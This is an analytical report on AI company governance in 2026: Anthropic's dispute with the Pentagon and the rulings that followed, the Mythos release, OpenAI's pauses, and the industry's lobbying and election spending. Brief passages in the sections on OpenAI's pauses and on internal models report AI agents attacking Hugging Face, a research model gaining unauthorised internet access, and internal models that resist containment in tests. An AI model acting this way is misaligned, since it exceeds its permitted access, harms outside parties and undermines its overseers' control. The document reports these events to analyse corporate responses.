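US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive hacking and analyzing foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons attack people without a human making the decision.

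That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous attacks and surveillance, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Dario Amodei thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, an objection that better models might remove. He also argued that existing law did not account for what AI can do with information about Americans, so surveillance could be lawful and still dangerous.

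On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would cut it off from other agencies and from anyone affiliated with the department, and designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government exclude a supplier. He also raised the possibility of instead using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26, saying the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

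The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began removing Claude within days. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws.

The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue of about $14 billion at the time. The threatened sanctions were much more serious. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) points out that Hegseth's announcement, taken literally, would have cut Anthropic off from a supplier of chips it needed to survive. Amodei had heard the threat two days before he refused, so managers could see at the time that restraint was costly, though he may have doubted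 that the government would carry out the threat or expected the courts to stop it.

Anthropic still wanted the customer. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that it supported all lawful national security uses apart from the two exceptions.

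The refusal also had commercial benefits. Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, which suggests its position helped with recruiting. But Amodei could not have counted on benefits large enough to offset the loss of every customer with a military contract.

Anthropic had already given up more revenue with less publicity. In September 2025 it stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. Amodei later said cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost several hundred million dollars. The decision also had a business case, since it made Claude harder for Chinese competitors to copy and pleased many officials in Washington.

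### OpenAI's contract with the same customer

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. According to the extracts OpenAI published, the agreement allowed the department to use its models for "all lawful purposes", the principle that Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI said the agreement nevertheless ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. It said it would supply the models only through the cloud, keep control of its safety systems and involve staff with security clearances.

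OpenAI's limit on weapons was weaker than Anthropic's. It applied only where law, regulation or department policy required human control, so the department could loosen it by changing its own policy. After criticism, Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had rushed the announcement, and the company added wording against intentional surveillance of Americans. Amodei told his staff in a memo that the safety measures in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater".

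OpenAI could reasonably argue that a supplier inside the department can do more to prevent misuse than one that has left. Anthropic could answer that the department had less reason to accept firm limits once a competitor would sell without them. Both companies are PBCs, yet they made opposite decisions about the same customer in the same week, so legal form alone cannot explain Anthropic's refusal. Differences between the Trust and the OpenAI Foundation might explain it, but no public evidence indicates that either body made the decision.

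The episode also fits Fried and Reiter's prediction that competitors will take whatever business a cautious company turns down. Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. The military kept its access to advanced AI, so Anthropic's refusal could reduce harm only if it led to better terms with OpenAI or drew public attention to the two uses.

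### What the courts have decided

Anthropic challenged the sanctions in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 26 | Federal district court, San Francisco | Temporarily blocks Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the first designation |
| April 8 | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refuses to suspend the second designation while the case continues |
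| August 27 | Federal district court, San Francisco | Rules against all three measures |
| September 25 | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upholds the second designation, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public. The first designation relied on a law about the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic posed this risk. Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts or alter a model once the department has installed it, and the officials who called the company a threat had continued to negotiate with it. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

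The second law, from 2018, is broader. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority read it to cover anyone who may "manipulate" a product to deny the customer its use, whatever the motive. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon will need new versions. They also thought Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, which would mean he was not punishing its views.

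The majority gave weight to a dispute that arose when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a real operation, reportedly the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic said this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, adds that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

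Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a serious argument for the department's position, objecting that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason to forbid a contractor to use Claude in work unrelated to the military.

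Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation. If the ruling stands, refusing a military customer's terms could become riskier for all six companies, whatever their charters contain.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

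### The effect on Anthropic's sales

Anthropic's total sales kept growing very quickly after the ban, and direct government business was never a large part of them. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) puts government agency contracts at less than 1% of annual revenue. One percent of the roughly $33 billion that Anthropic took in during the first nine months of the year would be $330 million.

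The larger risk came from private customers who also sell to the government. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the sanctions, and a partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told Lin's court that it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients if the sanctions took full effect, and that its 2026 revenue could fall by "multiple billions of dollars".

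That forecast came from a company seeking relief from a court. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions in lost business. Nobody outside the company can check this, because nobody knows how much Anthropic would have sold without the dispute. Amodei had been more reassuring in March, when he wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation did not affect the vast majority of customers.

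Strong sales also do not prove that the sanctions were harmless, because Lin blocked most of the sanctions within a month and the appeals court upheld the remaining designation only five days before the third quarter ended. Lawyers at Blank Rome have since advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Any resulting losses would appear in later accounts.

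In its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned that customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it also warned of "political backlash" over its views on safety. Investors still bought the shares, so the dispute did not shut the company out of the capital markets.

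### The restricted release of Mythos

On April 7, 2026, while the designation under the 2018 law was still in force, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and offered it only to selected organizations. Mythos was unusually good at finding software flaws, an ability criminals could use to break into computer systems. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it to organizations that maintain important software so they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

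Anthropic has not published an estimate of the sales it gave up, but it took in about $11.6 billion in the second quarter. If a general release would have raised that by 5%, the restriction cost about $580 million a quarter. The true figure could be much smaller, because Anthropic might not have had enough computing power to serve a large new model to everyone who wanted it.

Anthropic had other business reasons to restrict the release. Competitors cannot easily train on the answers of a model they cannot use, and early access gave Anthropic a way to win over large companies. It also gave officials a reason to deal with a supplier they had blacklisted. Anthropic briefed several agencies before it let outsiders use Mythos, and Amodei discussed cooperation with senior White House officials on April 17. Around the same time, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency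 and NASA began deploying the model. Anthropic could have wanted all of this and also sincerely feared a wave of hacking.

The trustees may have known about the plan in advance, because giving outside organizations access might have counted as one of the model transfers that Anthropic had to warn them about. But advance notice, or even a consultation, would be weak evidence that the Trust constrained the company. Evidence that managers wanted a general release and the trustees or their directors objected would be stronger, but none is public.

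### OpenAI's pauses and its postponed listing

On August 18, 2026, a month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Axios reported that OpenAI would pause some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a second, broader pause. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited internet access.

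Altman addressed the United Nations Security Council on September 23, during that second pause. He said, "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past," and promised to do so again, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026).

OpenAI has not published the cost. Judging by its revenue and operating loss, it was spending about $255 million a day in the third quarter. If the work it stopped accounted for a fifth of that spending, 11 days of that work cost about $560 million. OpenAI may have recovered some of this by using the idle computers to serve customers. The lost time could matter more than the money, since competitors presumably kept training their models.

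The pauses were probably more than publicity, since OpenAI resumed with new controls, including a ban on live internet access during training of its most advanced models and a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. But OpenAI also had strong self-interested reasons to stop. A second attack like the one on Hugging Face could have brought lawsuits and new laws, and state officials were already making inquiries. A conventional corporation that had lost control of a dangerous product might do the same, as carmakers do when they halt production to fix a defect.

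OpenAI's decision to postpone its stock market listing is harder to interpret. It filed confidentially in June, but by mid-September it had ruled out going public in 2026. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) links the decision to safety. Postponing could help safety if shareholders who watch the price every day would make managers less willing to pause. The delay also meant that OpenAI had to wait for money it could use.

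However, OpenAI only postponed its listing. It would have had to describe its heavy losses, the state inquiries and the Hugging Face incident in a prospectus, and any company in that position might wait. The decision would be better evidence of restraint if investors had been eager to buy the shares.

### Models that stay inside the companies

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026). Axios reported that these models are far more powerful than the public ones and that staff have found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think the problems are fixable, while others want training to stop. Employees are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

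OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make the model safe. An unreleased prototype led the Hugging Face attack, which supports Anthropic's point about internal models.

A company that withholds a model from customers gives up sales, but it can still use the model to write software and develop the next model. If the model speeds up that work, the company may gain on rivals while appearing cautious. Withholding a model is therefore a clearer sign of restraint when the company also limits how its own staff use it. It would help outsiders to know whether the Trust's directors or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can set such limits, and whether they have tried.

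### Refusals at the platform firms

Companies with conventional charters have made similar decisions. The table gives five examples.

| Company and year | What it gave up | What led to the decision | What limited the cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, 2010 | Its censored search service in mainland China | A cyberattack from China and disputes over censorship | A Chinese rival, Baidu, already led the market |
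| Google, 2018 | Renewal of Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage | Thousands of employees protested and some resigned | The initial contract was small |
| Amazon, 2020 | Sales of facial recognition to US police | National protests over the police killing of George Floyd | Police were a minor source of revenue |
| Meta, 2021 | Facebook's facial recognition system and the face data of over a billion people | Privacy lawsuits, including a $650 million settlement | The system earned little money directly |
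| Microsoft, 2025 | Some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit | Staff protests and a *Guardian* investigation into surveillance of Palestinians | Microsoft kept other contracts with Israel's military |

Project Maven is the closest parallel to Anthropic's dispute. Google's managers wanted the work, and leaked emails suggested that it could grow to $250 million a year. They gave it up because their employees objected; no trustee or charter provision was involved. Google then adopted principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

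Google also kept its chatbot technology from the public before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, partly because it feared for its reputation. Anthropic had finished an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back because its leaders worried that releasing it would speed up an AI race. Google depended on search advertising and had an obvious commercial reason to delay a chatbot, whereas Anthropic had almost no revenue to protect and gave up the chance to be first. Anthropic made this decision before it had announced the Trust, so the founders' convictions are a likelier explanation than the Trust.

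None of the platform firms' refusals carried a risk comparable to the one Anthropic took in February 2026. Most involved small customers or products with little direct revenue, and Google's withdrawal from China is the main exception. These cases show that companies can exercise restraint without a special legal form, but not whether such a form makes expensive restraint more likely.

Companies can also easily reverse these refusals. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Alphabet's shareholders and employees had no legal means of holding it to the pledge. Anthropic's two restrictions are not in its charter either, as far as anyone outside can tell, so a future chief executive could drop them unless the board objected.

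### Who made the decisions

Anthropic and OpenAI made seven of the decisions described here. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies, restricted Mythos and delayed the first Claude. OpenAI paused training twice and postponed its listing. No public evidence links any of the seven to a vote by Anthropic's Trust, an order from OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or a charter requirement. Zico Kolter testified that the committee requested two other delays, the only ones that outsiders can attribute to a formal overseer. Their cost is unknown.

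Executives were the visible decision-makers in all seven cases. Amodei negotiated with the Pentagon and signed the refusal, and Altman spoke for OpenAI about slowing down. Judge Lin's injunction made Anthropic's refusal much easier to sustain, but courts did not cause any of the seven decisions. State officials probably influenced OpenAI's pauses. At the platform firms, employees were decisive in Google's decision on Project Maven and helped bring about Microsoft's decision, while lawsuits came before Meta's.

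Anthropic's charter may have mattered indirectly. The company told Lin's court that dropping its limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The PBC form lets directors act on such a purpose at shareholders' expense, and the Trust's new right to choose most of the board would have made it hard for investors to replace Amodei. But there is no evidence that investors tried to replace him, and a conventional board could have defended the same refusal on business grounds.

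A change of leadership would give better evidence. If Amodei left and his successor wanted to accept "all lawful uses", the Trust's four directors could insist on keeping the two restrictions. Investors and perhaps the other founders would then press for the contract, and outsiders could see whether the company would keep the limits without Amodei, who had defended them.

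## Money spent on lobbying and elections

In 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna have given at least $25 million to a political network that wants light regulation. As far as the public record shows, no board, trust or foundation approved either set of gifts. Anthropic and OpenAI also lobby the federal government directly. They still spend much less on lobbying than Meta, Amazon or Google, but their spending has grown far faster.

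### What lobbying reports leave out

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organizations with their own lobbyists to report to Congress every quarter if their lobbying expenses exceed a threshold, currently $16,000. Each report gives one total for spending, which includes fees paid to outside lobbying firms. It also lists the subjects and bills the lobbyists discussed, and the agencies and chambers of Congress they contacted.

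A company doesn't have to disclose which officials it met, which side of a bill it took, or how much it spent lobbying on each subject. Meta spent $5.99 million in the second quarter of 2026 lobbying on child safety, privacy, AI, energy and other issues, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Outsiders can't tell how much of that concerned AI. People who spend less than a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying don't count as lobbyists, so a chief executive can meet senators without registering.

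The federal reports also miss several other ways of influencing policy:

- Trade associations file their own reports, which don't show how much each member paid toward a particular campaign.
- State lobbying falls under 50 separate sets of rules, although states have passed more AI laws than Congress has.
- Advertisements that urge the public to support or oppose a bill generally don't count as lobbying.
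- Grants to think tanks and universities don't count either, even if the research later helps the donor's case in Congress.
- Nonprofits that lobby must report what they spend, but they can usually keep their donors' names secret.

In October 2025, the nonprofit Build American AI was preparing a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rather than state AI regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). The group does not have to disclose its donors.

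In *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, added up lobbying spending by trade associations and 11 technology companies. The total was $20 million for the first quarter of 2026, or about $226,000 a day.

### Seven companies' lobbying totals

The table shows federal lobbying in millions of dollars. It includes Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, for comparison.

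| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 0.2–0.3 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.5 | Part of a joint 7.5 |
| OpenAI | 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 | Part of a joint 7.5 |
| Nvidia | Under 1 | 0.6–0.7 | 4.9 | 2.6 | Part of a joint 7.5 |
| Alphabet | About 14.5 | About 14.8 | 13.1–16.6 | 6.5 | Less than 5.9 |
| Meta | 19.3 | 24.4 | 26.3 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
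| Microsoft | About 10.5 | About 10.3 | 9.4–10.1 | 5.3 | Less than 5.9 |
| Amazon | About 19 | About 19 | 17.9 | 4.4 in the first quarter | Less than 5.9 |

The early lobbying figures for Anthropic and OpenAI come from secondary accounts. Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reports that Anthropic spent $210,000 in its first year of lobbying, though other counts are higher. PowerMap (2026) gives OpenAI's totals for 2023 and 2024. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI spent $2.22 million in the first half of 2026.

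Totals based on the same filings also differ. For 2025, *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Alphabet spent $13.1 million, while Raw Story, citing Issue One, reports $16.62 million. Several Alphabet businesses file separately, and the higher figure probably includes more of them.

*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 23% more than in the second, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group.

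That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. But *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.2 million for OpenAI and $1.25 million for Nvidia, a total of only $4.42 million. POGO may have added outside firms' reports to the companies' own, which would count some fees twice. If POGO's growth rate and the lower total are both right, the three companies spent about $5.4 million in the third quarter.

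Anthropic and OpenAI have quickly increased their spending on lobbying. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.6 million a year later, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). OpenAI's spending rose from $560,000 to $1 million over the same period.

Much of the increase in Anthropic's lobbying spending may have been self-defense. In early 2026 its lobbyists discussed military procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy", the subjects of its dispute with the Pentagon. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company, which took models offline and had to negotiate. Any company in that position would lobby. Anthropic also lobbied on AI safety standards and chip exports, but its reports don't show how much it spent on each issue.

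### Lobbying per dollar of revenue

Relative to its revenue, Anthropic lobbies more than the platform firms. In the second quarter of 2026 it spent $1.97 million on lobbying and took in about $11.6 billion:

$1.97 million ÷ $11.6 billion ≈ $170 for every $1 million of revenue

The same calculation gives about $131 for Meta in 2025 and $25 for Amazon.

Measuring lobbying spending against revenue makes large companies look more restrained than they are. Amazon's revenue includes groceries and warehouse services, which have little to do with AI policy, and a company ten times larger doesn't need ten times as many lobbyists to follow the same bill. Officials also respond to the meetings, staff and expertise a company can offer, which depend on its total lobbying budget. Amazon spent nearly six times as much on lobbying as Anthropic in 2025. Issue One counted 88 lobbyists for Alphabet alone in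 the first quarter of 2026, about one for every six members of Congress.

The ratio also changes quickly for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. If Anthropic had spent the same $1.97 million on lobbying in the third quarter, when its revenue reached $17 billion, the ratio would have fallen to about $116 per million dollars of revenue, below Meta's.

### Two networks with opposite aims

Both sides of the argument over AI regulation built political networks for the November 2026 congressional elections. Each network has one super PAC that supports Democrats, another that supports Republicans, and a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret.

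The political group Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and campaigns for light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It funds Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans, and it has a nonprofit called Build American AI. Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks technology companies' political spending, notes that Leading the Future copied the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake network and shares a strategist with it. Fairshake raised a very large sum, spent heavily against a few opponents and gave smaller amounts to friendly candidates in both parties.

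Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, formed a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by June 30, 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Leading the Future and its affiliates had announced more than $140 million in funding by April. Citation Needed's tracker shows $75.8 million for Leading the Future's three super PACs. The larger figure covers affiliated groups and may include unpaid pledges.

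AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

### Company money and personal money

News reports often describe these networks as "OpenAI's" and "Anthropic's", but much of the money came from individuals.

| Who gave | Amount | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | $40 million | Public First Action, for public education and policy work |
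| Meta | About $65 million committed | Its own committees, mainly for state elections |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million in 2025, with another $25 million pledged | Leading the Future |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, investors in OpenAI | $25 million each | Leading the Future |
| Dario Amodei and five Anthropic employees | More than $2.2 million | Public First's super PAC |

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies and wealthy individuals combined. The Center, which campaigns for stricter election-spending laws, reasonably combines the two to measure the industry's influence. Judging a company's governance, however, requires separating company money from individual money, because directors can control what the company spends but not what an executive spends personally.

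The known political spending at OpenAI came from individuals' own money. In *The Shell Game*, Maio disputes the company's claim that it has nothing to do with Leading the Future. He points out that Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's public affairs, helped create Fairshake and remained on the board of Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company that funded it. These connections suggest a shared strategy, but they don't show that OpenAI directed or funded the network. Outsiders can't rule out company funding either, because Build American AI doesn't name its donors.

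The Brockmans have other political interests. In 2025 they gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. Altman gave $1 million of his own money to Trump's inauguration, while Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft gave to it from company funds.

Meta's election spending clearly comes from the company itself. It set up several committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project, to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), had found only $1.9 million of Meta's spending by June 22, although Meta had committed $65 million. The gap is partly because state campaign reports are scattered and harder to follow than federal ones. Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon are not among the main named donors to either national network.

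### The limits on Anthropic's gift

Anthropic announced $20 million for Public First Action on February 12 (Anthropic, 2026) and another $20 million on July 21 (Anthropic, 2026). In July, the company said that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate. It had not mentioned this limit in February, when Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the money as going to a group that was backing candidates.

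The limit keeps Anthropic's dollars out of campaign advertisements, but the gift may still affect elections. Suppose a nonprofit has $20 million from other donors and plans to spend half on public education and half on elections. If Anthropic gives it $10 million for education, the nonprofit can move all its other money into elections, so the gift has in effect paid for $10 million of campaigning. If the nonprofit instead doubles its education work, the gift has paid for no campaigning.

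Public First Action did send other money into elections, passing at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to super PACs, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. Transformer notes the irony that the group campaigns for AI companies to be more open. Without seeing the group's internal budget, outsiders can't tell how much of that money Anthropic's gifts freed up.

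Federal law may also have influenced the limit. Companies with federal contracts may not contribute to federal candidates or to super PACs involved in federal elections, and Anthropic had an agreement with the Pentagon when it made the first gift. Executives and employees may still give their own money. Amodei gave $1 million to Public First's super PAC, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Amodei and five employees gave more than $2.2 million in total.

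### The campaign against Alex Bores

The most expensive fight was a primary for a safe Democratic seat in New York City. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan.

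Other totals differ. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counts $21.3 million from the two networks, or 42% of everything they spent on primaries. InternetUA puts spending by both sides above $29 million, possibly because it includes more groups.

Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. Leading the Future had defeated an author of a law it disliked and given other legislators a reason to avoid writing similar ones. But Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so his victory probably won the network little support in Congress. Bores thought the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

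In this race, the side that wanted more regulation spent nearly twice as much as the other side and lost. That spending also weakens a claim by Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action. He told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

### The November results

After the primaries, Leading the Future became much more cautious. By October 26 it had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left.

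The network spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive race. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that two of the network's super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Graham. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the network's spending at nearly $4.1 million, including the primary runoff.

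Public First's results were mixed. In Colorado it spent $600,000 against the Republican congressman Gabe Evans, who lost to Manny Rutinel. In Alabama it spent $960,000 supporting Rhett Marques in a primary, but he later lost the general election. In Nebraska it supported the eventual winner of the Senate race in his primary.

A super PAC's win rate can be very misleading. If it spends $50,000 on each of nine candidates who are certain to win and $5 million on one who loses, it can advertise a 90% success rate even though 92% of its money went toward the loss. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows a similar pattern in Fairshake's record. Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future's record is similarly hard to interpret because the group prefers safe seats.

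We can't conclude from the defeats that the money had no effect. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that opposition to data centers helped shape important races. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Given this opposition, Graham might have lost by more without the industry's help, or its help might have hurt her.

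A network can also influence politicians it never spends money on. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores may decide not to propose an AI bill, and that decision will not appear in election results. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but its effects on new legislation may take years to appear.

There is also a dispute over where Leading the Future's money went. *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint that the Campaign Legal Center filed with the Federal Election Commission in May 2026. The complaint alleges that Think Big and American Mission hid their real suppliers by paying through shell companies. Bot Mutiny, citing Sledge's analysis, puts the payments through new Delaware corporations at more than $30 million. If the allegation is right, even spending that appears in public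 reports can be difficult to trace.

### Who has to approve political spending

American law doesn't require directors or shareholders to approve a company's political donations, but a board can set its own rules. Some conventional companies have done so, including Microsoft and Amazon, where board committees review political spending and the company publishes information about it. A review is weaker than a veto, but it gives directors a regular chance to object.

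Anthropic's managers can make political gifts unless the board stops them or has reserved the decision for itself. The company explained its reasons for giving to Public First Action in two announcements, but did not say whether the board or the Trust had approved the gifts, which they may have discussed privately. The gifts totaled $40 million, more than eleven times what Anthropic reported for lobbying in the first half of the year but only about 0.1% of its revenue for the first nine months, so managers may have considered them too small to need a board vote.

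The Trust's directors could demand a vote on future gifts if they all agreed, but they might have strong political views of their own. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Reed Hastings and his wife have given more than $20 million to Democrats in recent years. Chris Liddell worked in Trump's first White House. Directors from both parties might keep the company from becoming partisan, but they have no obvious reason to oppose political spending in general.

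Anthropic's promise to keep its public benefit fund's equity out of politics would not have stopped either donation, because the promise came in October and does not cover the company's revenue.

OpenAI's overseers have no clearer role in political spending, since the restructuring agreements don't mention lobbying or elections. Nobody at OpenAI needs to approve the Brockmans' political donations, because the Brockmans are giving their own money. The board could require senior executives to disclose large political donations or to stay out of elections that concern AI policy. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have such a rule.

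Under both structures, an executive whose fortune depends on the company's success can therefore spend tens of millions of dollars to influence its regulators, and the trustees or directors who protect the mission have no say in it. Zuckerberg could do the same at Meta, and he can also direct the company's own money to this purpose with little risk that shareholders will remove him.

### Two readings of Anthropic's spending

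Anthropic presents its donations as a counterweight to groups that oppose AI safeguards. In February it argued that "vast resources" had gone to these groups, while few organizations supported safeguards. The timing fits this account, because Leading the Future had already raised $50.1 million in 2025, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026), and had chosen Bores as a target. If one side can end the career of a legislator who regulates AI, other legislators may need to know that someone will defend them. Anthropic also says that the policies it supports would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself.

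Critics say Anthropic is buying influence to get policies that suit it. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat and technology researcher, told Earle that "you get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors". Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that big companies have no need to capture AI regulations because they originate them. A company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue can easily pay for audits and security staff that a smaller rival would struggle to afford. Some of Anthropic's other aims, such as tighter controls on chip exports and on the copying of models, would directly hurt its Chinese competitors.

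Anthropic answers that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. That would protect most small companies, but not a new competitor about to reach the frontier. The Campaign Legal Center has a different objection. It thinks spending this much is undemocratic even for a good cause, because it lets a few rich companies and individuals drown out everyone else.

The two readings are compatible, since Anthropic's leaders may sincerely believe that AI needs regulation and also expect to cope with it better than their rivals. But the company made the gifts to gain influence, so they don't count as restraint at its own expense. It could have supported the same laws publicly without funding a campaign, as many researchers do, though probably with less effect.

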